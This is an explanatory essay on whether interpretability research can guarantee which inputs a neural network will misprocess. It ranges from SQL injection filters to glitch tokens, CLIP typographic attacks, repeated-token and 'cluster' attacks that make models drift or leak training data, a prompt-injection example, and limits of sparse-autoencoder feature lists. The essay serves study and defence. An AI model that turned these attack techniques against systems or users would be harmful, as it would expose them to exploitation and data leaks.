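# Can interpretability guarantee which inputs a neural network will misprocess?

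## What a guarantee about inputs would have to say

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that engineers fit to data, rather than from rules written line by line. Interpretability is the research field that tries to work out what those numbers compute. One hope is that someone who understood a network's internals well enough might know in advance which inputs it will get wrong or answer harmfully, and could keep those inputs out. Some ordinary software already has a proven protection of this kind, so we can look there to see what such a proof consists of.

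### Keeping bad input out of a database

Input sanitisation means rejecting or rewriting inputs before a system processes them, to make them safe. The textbook example involves SQL, the language web applications use to send commands to databases. A careless application builds each command by inserting the user's text directly into a partly written query. In *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), Su and Wassermann described a login page that does this. A visitor types `' OR 'a'='a` into the password box. The first quote mark closes the password string early and the rest becomes part of the command, so the database looks for accounts where the name and an empty password match, or where "a" equals "a". Every account meets that condition, so the visitor gets in.

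The obvious repair, a list of forbidden strings, covers only the attacks that somebody has already thought of. An application that bans the quote mark rejects a customer called O'Brian and is still open to attack, because a query that expects a number has no quotes to close. In another of Su and Wassermann's examples, a user who enters `2 OR 1=1` as a credit card type gets back every card number in the table. Relying on an incomplete list is a common enough mistake to have its own entry, *CWE-184*, in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. One example there is code that deletes the word "script" from user input but lets "SCRIPT" through. MITRE advises developers to use such lists only for spotting suspicious activity, and to rely on checks that recognise good input.

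The better repair is to change the design by using a parameterised query. The programmer sends the command first, with a placeholder for the user's text, and supplies the text as a value once the command is fixed. According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a standard guide for web developers, the database will then separate code from data whatever the user types. Someone who enters `tom' or '1'='1` only starts a search for a user with that name. OWASP offers no such assurance for "escaping", which neutralises dangerous characters one by one, and strongly discourages it.

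A parameterised query rejects no input. For applications that still build queries by joining strings, Su and Wassermann built a filter called SQLCheck. It puts markers around each piece of user text, keeps them in place as the application builds the query, and then parses the query into its grammatical tree. The query passes only if each marked piece fills exactly one slot of a permitted kind, such as a number or a name. The text `2` fills a number slot, while `2 OR 1=1` spans several slots and fails. Su and Wassermann proved that the filter passes a query if and only if the query is grammatical and is not an injection attack under their definition. They also tested it on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. In each language it stopped all 18,424 attack attempts and passed all 3,824 legitimate requests. The theorem covers every possible input string, and they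 treat the tests as a check that they implemented the filter correctly.

Even this proof does not guarantee that the database is safe. It assumes markers that no user can type, but the working version used random four-letter strings, and Su and Wassermann concede that an attacker could find them by exhaustive search (they also describe a fix). A more serious problem is that the 2006 theorem, though true, relies on a slightly wrong definition of an attack. In *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), Ray and Ligatti pointed out that a user who enters `exit()` where the application expects a PIN has filled exactly one slot, a function call. Unless an engineer has ruled out function calls, the filter passes it, and the attacker can bring down the database. The filter also reports an attack when an application joins a file name and a file extension that were typed separately, although the user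 has injected no code. Engineers can tighten the list of permitted slots, but Ray and Ligatti doubt that they would know exactly which to permit.

### The same problem for a network

Write *f* for the network, *X* for the set of possible inputs and *f(x)* for the output on input *x*. A specification *S(x, y)* is a precise statement that is true when *y* is an acceptable output for *x*. The misprocessed inputs are then

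*B* = { *x* in *X* : *S(x, f(x))* is false }.

A filter accepts some subset *A* of *X* and rejects the rest. It is sound if *A* and *B* share no member, so that it never accepts a misprocessed input, though it may reject good ones. This definition does not depend on where *x* came from, so a sound filter also stops adversarial inputs, which somebody chose or altered to make the model fail. If the network picks its words partly at random, as chat models usually do, either the specification must hold for every output the network could produce or the random draws must count as part of *x*.

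Soundness alone costs nothing. A filter that rejects everything has an empty *A*, which shares no member with anything. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same complaint about defences for language models, where refusing all requests yields a model that is safe and useless. A claim of soundness therefore needs a second number beside it, the share of good inputs that the filter accepts:

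usefulness = (size of *A* outside *B*) / (size of *X* outside *B*).

For a chat service, it makes more sense to weight each input by how often real users send it. Nearly all possible strings of characters are gibberish, so a filter could accept 99% of them and still block every sentence of English.

The problem is easy if a computer can evaluate *S* and the output does no damage before it is checked. The filter can then run the network, check the output, and withhold it if the check fails. This filter is sound and rejects nothing good. Reading the network's internals helps only when a computer can't check the output, when the check would come too late, or when an engineer wants to know what is in *B* before deploying the system.

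### Four kinds of assurance

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. For example, suppose a toy network is meant to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 possible pairs, and *S* holds for a pair when the network outputs the correct sum.

A worst-case guarantee is a proved statement that holds for every input in a stated set. Here anyone could obtain one by running the network on all 10,000 pairs. It would not cover 100 + 7, which is outside the set.

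An average-case bound is a proved limit on the share of inputs misprocessed. A proof that the network gets at most 1% of the 10,000 pairs wrong allows 100 bad pairs and need not identify any of them. A tight enough bound becomes a worst-case guarantee in a domain this small, because a share below one in 10,000 must be zero. But there are about 10^470 possible text prompts of 100 tokens (word fragments) with a vocabulary of 50,000, so a proof that the model misprocesses at most one in a billion of them would still allow 10^461 failures. A bound can also be vacuous, meaning true but too loose to be useful, like a proof that accuracy is at least 0%.

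A statistical estimate relies on sampling rather than a proof about the network. A tester who draws 3,000 pairs at random and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. This figure holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, so it doesn't apply if users send a different mix.

A test result covers only the inputs that somebody tried. If a tester picks 500 difficult sums and the network gets them all right, confidence about other sums depends on judging that the 500 were well chosen. SQLCheck's 18,424 blocked attacks are a test result of this kind, while its theorem is a worst-case guarantee.

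The kind of guarantee an operator needs depends on who supplies the inputs. A low average failure rate may be enough when ordinary users come across failures by accident. Someone looking for a failure needs to find only one and won't sample inputs at random, so against them only a worst-case guarantee is enough by itself.

### Why "harmful" is harder to specify than "wrong sum"

Everything so far takes *S* as given. For addition, *S* is one line of arithmetic. For image recognition, researchers had to settle for a substitute, which requires the network to give a photograph the same label after an attacker changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Rando and colleagues call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient for real robustness, and they note that the field has largely failed to achieve even that. But the substitute defines both the set of inputs and what counts as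 a failure, so there is a definite claim to prove.

A jailbreak is an input that gets past a language model's safeguards and makes it produce harmful content. For jailbreaks, both the limit on inputs and a clear definition of failure are missing. The attacker may send anything, such as a role-play, a very long conversation or a string of nonsense characters. The search can't be limited to a small neighbourhood around a starting input, because harmful answers are unwelcome whatever the prompt was. It is also unclear which successful attacks should count. A model that obeys the request "please repeat" followed by some harmful text has produced harmful text, but Rando and colleagues regard this as a trivial attack that reveals no meaningful new vulnerability.

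"Harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies judged harm by searching the output for particular phrases. Most now use a second language model as the judge. According to Rando and colleagues, these judges are less reliable than human ones, many implementations count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, and attackers can fool the judge too. Harm can also be hard for people to judge, since a non-expert cannot easily tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would yield a working bomb.

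If the judge model replaces *S*, *B* becomes the set of inputs whose answers the judge rejects, and a filter proved sound for that set inherits every mistake the judge makes. This is Ray and Ligatti's objection again, with a far vaguer definition. Another problem is that *S* takes only a prompt and an answer, while whether a paragraph of chemistry is harmful may depend on who is reading it and what they already know.

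Narrower specifications avoid much of this difficulty. For example, a program can check whether an output contains a particular password. A worst-case guarantee that no output will contain it would be useful, but it would be far from a guarantee against harm.

### What looking inside is supposed to add

The database repair also relied on a boundary between commands and data, which language models lack. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model has to process, such as a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate. David C explains the difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can use a parameterised query to keep them separate, but a language model predicts the next token from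 all the text so far and has no internal boundary to enforce. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection completely. He also warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways, and prefers to limit what the system around the model can do.

If no grammar of the input separates safe text from unsafe text, something inside the network might. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expressed this hope in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that jailbreaks can currently be discovered only empirically, but that if developers could look inside models, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks".

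While a network processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in those activations. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model, and when they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Networks store more features than their activations have dimensions, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This overlap is the main reason that interpreting single neurons (the individual numbers in the list) mostly fails.

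To pull the overlapping directions apart, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network that rewrites the activations *h* as a combination of a few features from a large learned list:

*h* ≈ *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*v*ₙ,

where the *v*s are feature directions and nearly all the *c*s are zero for any one input. The October 2023 entry in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes the method on a language model with a single layer. By the time of his essay, Amodei could report more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He added that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts.

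A circuit is a part of the network that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour. In Amodei's example, the network is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". An SAE is also a kind of replacement network, an interpretable network that researchers read in place of the original computation. A transcoder, which imitates what a layer does to its input, is another. The formula above uses ≈ rather than =, so a proof about the replacement supports conclusions about *f* only if someone also proves how far apart the two can be.

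Blocking *all* jailbreaks means having a sound filter, in the sense used earlier, and a worst-case guarantee over every prompt. Amodei does not explain how looking inside a model would achieve this, though a complete list of the model's features is an obvious candidate. He says only "might", and his aims elsewhere in the essay are more modest. He wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, and he gives Anthropic's goal for 2027 as reliably detecting *most* model problems. Such a diagnostic could be very valuable and still miss some jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues (two of the four work at Anthropic) had meanwhile concluded that there is little hope of principled defences for language models while the objectives lack formal definitions and the attacks lack bounds. Better tools for reading activations do not by themselves provide those definitions or bounds.

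It is unclear whether Amodei would still write the sentence about jailbreaks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he called for mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He neither repeats nor withdraws his 2025 hope there, and he asks the law to require assurance from tests and audits.

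## Failures predicted from a model's internals

The best evidence for Amodei's hope comes from studies in which researchers looked inside a network and worked out what kind of input it would get wrong. Most of these failures are small, such as a word the model can't repeat or a list it closes with too few brackets. Small failures are convenient to study because people can agree on the correct output.

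### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model then looks up a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Engineers usually build the vocabulary beforehand by repeatedly merging neighbouring fragments in a sample of text. If that sample differs from the text the model later trains on, the vocabulary can include tokens that rarely appear in training. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several odd tokens in the coding model StarCoder2, including "Ostschwizertütsch", to a single file of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect.

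People call these glitch tokens because a model given one may produce nonsense. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". Land and Bartolo gave several commercial models a list of supposed passwords containing such tokens and asked for an exact copy. Every OpenAI model they tested that predated GPT-4o got many of them wrong. Some then couldn't distinguish the original strings from their own incorrect copies.

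These tokens are easy to find from their input embeddings. At each step, the training algorithm adjusts the embeddings of the tokens that occur in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the numbers in every embedding slightly towards zero at each step. The embedding of a token that never occurs therefore only shrinks, so a very small norm ‖*e*‖ (the embedding's geometric length) suggests that the token rarely occurred in the training text.

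This doesn't work for models that use one table both for reading tokens and for predicting them. In those models every training step also changes the rows of absent tokens, because the model is learning not to predict them. All these rows receive similar changes, so they end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take some tokens that they know to be unused, average their rows to get a reference vector *u*, and calculate for each token *i*

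*C*ᵢ = 1 − (*e*ᵢ · *u*) / (‖*e*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*‖).

This number is close to 0 when the token's row points the same way as the unused ones.

Both calculations only rank tokens by how suspicious they are, so Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% with three repetitive prompts that would lead a model to output almost any normal token. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in all three. Across 24 open models, confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers built the tokenizer from the model's training data, had only 10. Qwen1.5 32B, whose developers had extended a large vocabulary from OpenAI, had 2,450.

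For one model, OLMo v1.7, they ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens instead of only the 2% with the most suspicious embeddings. (Eligible tokens exclude fragments of characters and tokens that no text can produce.) The test found 191 failures, of which 175 were among the 993 tokens in that 2%. Testing only those tokens would therefore have missed 16 failures, or about 8%.

Researchers have a complete list of the 191 OLMo tokens that fail under the 1% rule on these three prompts. They could test every token because the vocabulary is finite, and three prompts per token comes to only about 149,000 runs. Nobody can check every context this way, because there are already 2.5 billion pairs of tokens and vastly more texts of ordinary length. Land and Bartolo say that some tokens that pass in the three repetitive prompts still cause trouble in others, mainly because their threshold is strict.

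The list also applies only to one model. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although the two share a tokenizer. Some of the strings that confused Claude 2.1 had no effect on the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer. An operator who wants to block glitch tokens has to repeat the search for each new model. The models in this study all date from 2024 or earlier.

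### Written words that mislead image models

CLIP is a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on images paired with captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a set of written labels and picking the closest match. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to one concept in many forms, including a "Spider-Man" neuron. OpenAI wrote at the time that this degree of abstraction exposed the model to a new kind of attack, called a typographic attack. Sticking a handwritten label on an object can make CLIP classify the object as whatever the label names.

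Later work located the parts of the network responsible. CLIP's image half and modern language models are transformers, which keep a list of activations for each position in the input (a patch of the picture or a token of text) and update these lists layer by layer. Components called attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the positions it can read from, then takes a weighted average of the information from them. CLIP's image half has one extra position that gathers a summary of the whole picture.

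Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, first trained probes (small classifiers) on the activations at the summary position to identify a word added to a picture. The probes did badly in the early layers, but their accuracy jumped in the second half of the network and was above 99% by the last layer. Accuracy at naming the object rose gradually, so the sudden jump for the word suggested that a few specific components were bringing in the text.

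To find them, Hufe and colleagues pasted text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured what share of the summary position's attention to the picture went to the patches with text. A few heads, all in the second half of the layers, scored far above the rest. The researchers then went down the ranking, switching off each head's contribution to the summary position and keeping it off only if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. They switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and no more than about 10% of the heads in any model.

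They also checked that these heads cause the problem. They left the heads on but forced them to attend more to the summary position itself and less to the picture, which weakened the attacks. In their example, the model's classification of a picture of a firearm with the word "banana" on it changed from 96.8% banana to 75.4% firearm.

The table gives the accuracy that Hufe and colleagues measured for five sizes of CLIP, from smallest to largest, on 100 categories of everyday images. The last column shows, for comparison, the accuracy when ordinary text-recognition software finds and blurs any writing in the picture before the unmodified model classifies it.

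| Model | No text added (%) | Misleading text (%) | Misleading text, heads off (%) | Misleading text, blurred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 74.4 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| L | 79.8 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| H | 83.7 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| G | 83.2 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| bigG | 85.1 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

Switching off the heads recovers much of the lost accuracy. It also raised accuracy on three collections of real photographs with labels on Post-it notes, by 9 to 31 percentage points depending on the model and collection. In a model for classifying skin lesions, misleading text lowered accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads raised it to 81.4%.

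But blurring the text works better at every size and requires no knowledge of the network. It is also plainly a form of input sanitisation. Hufe and colleagues reply that blurring adds work for every picture, whereas they modify a model once, with no extra work afterwards. They also argue that blurring reveals nothing about why the model fails, which is true but matters less to someone who only wants to keep bad inputs out.

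The inputs predicted to fail here are pictures with writing that names something else. There are far too many to list, so all the evidence comes from samples. Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around their defence. They say such attacks aren't feasible because attackers can't use gradients on written text to calculate which small change would help most. An attacker could still try thousands of words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works. The researchers also warn that someone might craft pictures that make the responsible heads attend more strongly to text.

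The modified models also read worse, losing between 8 and 30 percentage points on a word-recognition test. Information about text in an image can still reach systems that use CLIP's outputs for individual image patches as well as its summary, as many image-reading chatbots do.

### Repeating one word too many times

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word could make it switch to unrelated text, some of it memorised from its training data. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues traced the same behaviour in smaller open models to how these models recognise the first token of a text (*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, 2025). When one of their prompts repeated the word "poem", Meta's LLaMA-1 ended up writing about the Industrial Revolution in the United States.

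Language models tend to put a lot of attention on the first token, whatever it happens to be. Researchers call it an attention sink. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token works like a bias, a constant that the model can add regardless of the content. For this to work, the network has to recognise which token is first, and LLaMA-2 does so in a roundabout way:

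1. In the first layer, attention heads favour any token other than the one doing the looking. The first token can't look ahead, so it can only attend to itself, and this gives it distinctive activations.
2. In the next layer, one or two particular neurons react to those activations and add very large values at that position.
3. In later layers, the large values attract attention.

When the text is "poem" repeated many times, each "poem" has no different token to attend to except the few words of the instruction. Averaging over the identical copies gives the same result as if each "poem" attended only to itself. The heads therefore treat the later copies like first tokens, and the same neurons add large values to all of them. When Yona and colleagues switched off these neurons, the large values shrank for both the first token and the repeated ones.

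A short calculation shows why the instruction at the beginning doesn't help for long. Suppose there are *k* tokens before the repetition starts and *n* copies of the repeated token. A head turns a score *s* for each position into a weight proportional to *e*ˢ. If every score lies between −*M* and *M*, then

total weight on the earlier tokens ≤ *k e*ᴹ / (*n e*⁻ᴹ) = (*k*/*n*) *e*²ᴹ.

This goes to zero as *n* grows. Yona and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a whole transformer. As a token is repeated without limit, the activations at its last copy approach those for the token on its own. The theorem requires the position encoding to be bounded and to affect only the attention scores.

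This proof covers a class of inputs, but it concerns an infinite limit, and real prompts have a maximum length. Yona and colleagues therefore had to measure how many repetitions the effect takes in practice. They report about 450 for LLaMA-1, 1,000 for LLaMA-2, 1,200 for Mistral 7B and 4,000 for Llama 3. Some words, including "Another", "bit" and "dust", didn't produce the effect in LLaMA-2 at all, and the researchers don't know why. So although they know the mechanism, they can't say exactly which repeated words will cause a failure.

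Yona and colleagues used the mechanism to find inputs that don't look repetitive. In LLaMA-2, different heads in the first layer handle different groups of tokens, and for many tokens a single head is enough to produce the "first token" activations. The researchers reasoned that two different tokens from the same group might wrongly trigger these activations. They tried "Sch Com", two fragments from one head's group, and "elements description", from another's. Both tokens in each pair received unusually large activations. A filter for repeated words would miss these inputs, which the researchers call a cluster attack.

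Yona and colleagues printed long lists of tokens for three of the groups, which show what the class looks like. They did not measure how often a cluster attack causes the second half of the failure, in which the large activations lead the model to produce unrelated text or leak training data. The evidence for the extended class is therefore weaker than for plain repetition.

Their repair targets the neuron that produces the large values. It copies this neuron's activation at the second token, where it should be normal, to every later position. They show examples in which the patched model no longer drifts. The repair changed scores on five standard benchmarks by between +0.97 and −1.83 points, which they call negligible. It assumes that the second token is ordinary, but in "Sch Com" it doesn't seem to be.

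### Counting the characters in a line

Much of the text on the internet has line breaks at a fixed width, such as 80 characters. To continue such text correctly, a model has to determine whether the next word will fit on the line. This is hard because the model receives tokens rather than letters and has to infer the width from the text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so they knew where each break belonged. By the third line, the model placed breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

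In a dictionary of 10 million features, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that respond to the number of characters so far in the current line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two neighbouring features are active at once. Together, the ten features trace out a curve. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

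The model represents the width of the text on a similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve so that it closely matches the other when the line has roughly a set number of characters left. That number differs between heads, so several heads together give a more precise estimate of the space remaining. Finally, the model combines this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write, and predicts a line break if the word will not fit.

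Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the count inside the model. They used a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and replaced the activations *a* with

*a* − (average for 42 characters) + (average for *c* characters),

for various values of *c*. They did this in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. When they deleted those dimensions altogether, the model got much worse at predicting line breaks and hardly any worse at predicting other tokens.

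Once researchers knew which attention heads the model used to track its position in a line of text, they could look for text that would disrupt those heads. They report character sequences that particular heads attend to and that distort the model's estimate of its position. They call these sequences visual illusions, by analogy with drawings that make people misjudge a length. A reader who looked only at the text would have no reason to expect these sequences to cause errors.

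The illusions serve mainly as another check on the explanation. If the explanation is right, inputs that interfere with a certain head should cause a certain error, and they do. The strings are examples of inputs that fail as predicted, which is enough for this check, but a filter would need all such inputs.

It is also unclear how far the account extends to other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it places line breaks. It also compared automatically written descriptions of features with what the features did, and found that some descriptions were wrong. Someone who relied on such descriptions to predict failures could easily test the wrong inputs.

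### A network with few connections

The models above are hard to study because almost every neuron connects to many others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided some of this difficulty by training language models with very few connections. They started with an ordinary network and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in their sparsest models.

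Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model must close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, removing parts by freezing their activations at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Removing only the few parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

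In another task, the model has to close a list in Python. A flat list such as `[1, 2` needs one closing bracket, while a nested list such as `[[1, 2` needs two. Gao and colleagues found that the embedding of an opening bracket first activates a few "bracket detectors". An attention head then averages a detector's value over all the tokens so far, which gives a rough measure of depth. A second head compares this average with a threshold, and the model writes two closing brackets only if the average exceeds it.

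Anyone who knows this can see two ways to fool the model. Write *b* for the number of opening brackets so far, *n* for the number of tokens, and *a* and *t* for constants. In simplified form, the model predicts two closing brackets when

*a b* / *n* > *t*.

The correct answer depends on which brackets are still open, but the model's rule depends on the share of tokens that are opening brackets. Extra opening brackets in an earlier comment raise this share, which should make the model close a flat list as if it were nested. A very long list lowers it, which should make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues tested both cases on the full model, and both errors occurred. With longer lists, the error followed the strength of the internal depth signal, as they had predicted.

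No other study here comes as close to describing a whole class of failures in advance. The inequality gives a definite prediction for each of infinitely many inputs. But the researchers showed the errors on examples and did not prove that the inequality describes the full model. They are "reasonably confident" of the three steps on the kind of text used in the task. The parts of the circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and to get a clean circuit the researchers removed or merged some parts that looked redundant. They acknowledge that merging parts can hide superposition, that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would need a stricter one.

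The method also takes a lot of time and computing power. Gao and colleagues picked three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a working day on each. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of equal ability, and the researchers doubt that such models will ever match the most capable systems. They have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, learning to translate between the two sets of activations, so that findings about one might carry over to the other. They describe the results as preliminary.

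### Whether ordinary testing would have been enough

In several of these cases, people could have found the failure without examining the model's internals, and sometimes they did. Nasr and colleagues discovered the problem with repeated words more than a year before Yona and colleagues explained it. According to the CLIP study's contribution notes, Alec Radford, who developed the model, first observed that it was learning to read. He proposed typographic attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify pictures. The study of its neurons was part of the same project and may have helped, but a tester could have found the same failure by sticking handwritten notes on objects.

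For glitch tokens, reading the embeddings mainly saves time. The check of OLMo's whole vocabulary using only prompts found 16 glitch tokens that the embeddings had missed. It took about 50 times as many runs, which is feasible for a model of that size. Reading the embeddings would be more useful if each test were slow or expensive.

The bracket errors are a less clear example. Gao and colleagues found that the problem with long lists also affects ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits they had not examined, so a tester who tried longer and longer lists on an ordinary model would have seen it. But I doubt that many testers would have thought to try this, or to put stray brackets in a comment. The circuit was useful here as a guide to what to test.

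The cluster attack is the best example of a predicted failure that ordinary testing would probably have missed. LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens form about a billion possible pairs, and nothing about "Sch Com" looks suspicious. The strings that disturb the line count are similar. Gurnee and colleagues mention that they made little progress when they first tried to study line breaks without their dictionary of features, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. In both cases, the researchers showed that some unexpected inputs cause trouble but did not find out how many others there are.

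None of the repairs has been proven to work on every input in its class. Land and Bartolo suggest that developers could use their lists to sanitise inputs, but they did not build such a filter. A filter that blocked all 191 tokens would guarantee only that OLMo gives each remaining token a probability of at least 1% in one of three prompts. Even with the responsible heads switched off, CLIP makes more mistakes on pictures with misleading text than on clean ones. Yona and colleagues concede that their patch does not fully remove this type of transformer's weakness to repeated tokens.

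Gao and colleagues did not try to repair the bracket counter. If the simplified inequality is right, adjusting the threshold *t* would not fix it. Lowering *t* would help with long nested lists but make the model close more short flat lists with two brackets, and a long enough nested list would still fail at any positive *t*.

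## Can a list of features rule out harmful processing?

The researchers who predicted the bracket errors had worked out one circuit in a small network. They could explain how that circuit fails, but not what the rest of the network does. Ruling out every harmful input would require accounting for everything the network computes. In 2022, a group led by researchers at Anthropic suggested that a complete list of a network's features might make this possible.

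### The proposal and what it assumes

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They suggested identifying every feature in the network and going through them all. They hoped that a full list would provide a universal quantifier, meaning that someone could make a claim about every feature in a model. They described this as a significant step towards showing that certain types of circuit don't exist. The list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for. People now call the idea enumerative safety.

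Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, returned to the idea a year later in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023). He says he would like to be able to claim that "a model will never lie". He points out that machine learning normally deals with averages over expected inputs, while this claim is about the worst case on inputs unlike the training data. A complete set of features might offer "a hook to enumerate over", but he calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

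Hardly any useful model would lack a feature for lying, because even a model that summarises crime novels has to represent it. Researchers can therefore rarely use the feature's absence to argue that a model can't lie. A more realistic claim is that the feature never shapes the model's own answers, but to support that, researchers need to know how features connect as well as which ones exist.

A weighted sum of the listed feature directions only approximates the activations, so let *e* be the part that it fails to reproduce. To get from the list to a guarantee, researchers need five premises:

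1. The list is complete, so it includes every feature that the network uses on any permitted input.
2. The reconstruction is accurate, so *e* is always too small to change what the network does.
3. The labels are right on every input, including inputs unlike the examples that researchers used to write them.
4. Harmful processing always uses a listed feature whose label gives it away.
5. Researchers can trace features back to inputs and work out which inputs activate each one.

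The first four would justify a filter that runs the network and rejects any input that activates a harmful feature. The fifth is necessary to know the bad inputs in advance.

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to get a list of a network's features. Engineers could build a network without superposition, find the overlapping directions in an ordinary network after training, or combine the two by making superposition milder and then decoding it. They thought that any of these could work in small networks but would be very difficult in large language models. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders take the second approach, and Elhage and colleagues warned that anyone taking it won't know how many features to look for. They also thought that understanding a model on one narrow kind of text wouldn't be enough, since a safety claim has to cover unusual inputs too.

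### Different training runs give different lists

If a network has one true list of features, two attempts to find it should largely agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with room for 32,768 features, on activations from the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order for both. Only the SAEs' random starting values differed.

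The features in an SAE come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs every feature in one SAE with a feature in the other and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. An SAE has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for rebuilding the activations. They counted a feature as shared if matching on each direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Only 42% of the features were shared.

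Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. The nine SAEs had about 103,000 unmatched features in total, more than three times the number of features in any one SAE. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Agreement was lower on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, where two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features. On Pythia, larger SAEs also agreed less, though longer training increased agreement. Earlier studies found that over 90% of features matched in GPT-2, but they used smaller SAEs and an older training method that Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable.

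Some of the unmatched features are meaningful. For example, one SAE had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature assigned to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE could easily have missed the legal feature.

SAEs may find different features because a network has very many of them and each SAE finds a different part. Researchers could then pool many SAEs until the combined list stopped growing. Alternatively, there may be no single correct list, because an SAE can divide up the same activations in many equally good ways. Paulo and Belrose lean towards the second explanation and recommend treating the features as a useful breakdown of the activations, not as an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

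Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives an example of how this could happen. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, it has six features, but a large SAE might instead learn nine, one for each coloured shape. Training might favour the nine because it rewards an SAE for using few features at a time, and a red circle would then need one feature instead of two. The line counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku raises a similar problem. Ten features covered its curve, but presumably nine or twelve would have worked as well.

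In some cases the data cannot settle which features are real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, gives the example of two features that always occur together in the data. No method that only tries to reconstruct activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If they always have the same strength *c*, for instance, then

*c v*₁ + *c v*₂ = *c*(*v*₁ + *v*₂),

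and one feature pointing along the sum reconstructs the activations perfectly. An attacker might later write an input with one of the two features but not the other, and the list would have no correct entry for it.

### Concepts too rare to make the list

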